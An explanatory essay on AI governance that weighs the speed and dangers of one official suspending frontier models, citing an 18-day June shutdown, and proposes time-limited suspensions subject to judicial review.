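When a few companies run the most capable models, a government can act quickly. One government needed only one letter to take two models away from everyone who used them. If Fable 5 had been helping thousands of people to attack hospitals, that speed could have saved lives. Regulators can also examine each company more closely when there are fewer to inspect.

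The same speed is dangerous if the order is mistaken or dishonest. The June order cut off people using the models to repair software, along with anyone misusing them. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while allowing a rival's. The think tank opposes this administration, but its example applies to any president.

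Companies can abuse concentrated control too, for example by refusing to serve a competitor. Gao reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that restricting open-weight models would leave the market to a few closed companies. All three would gain commercially from open models, but their concern is reasonable, because a customer banned by every large host can only use a model it can run itself.

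How much enforcement power to concentrate in one person depends partly on how fast the harm could spread. An immediate order from a single official is justified if a model might help someone release a pathogen, because waiting a week could be too late. It is not justified if the model only makes routine hacking a little easier, especially when other models can do the same.

A law could allow for both cases by letting an official suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge to approve any extension. The judge would decide based on written reasons and technical evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a seven-day limit would have brought the government's evidence before a court while the models were still off. Judges may be slow to question officials who cite national security, as they often are in other fields, and they would need independent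 experts to test the claims. Even so, the government would have had to explain to someone outside the executive branch why it had switched off the models, and Anthropic and its customers could have disputed that explanation in court.
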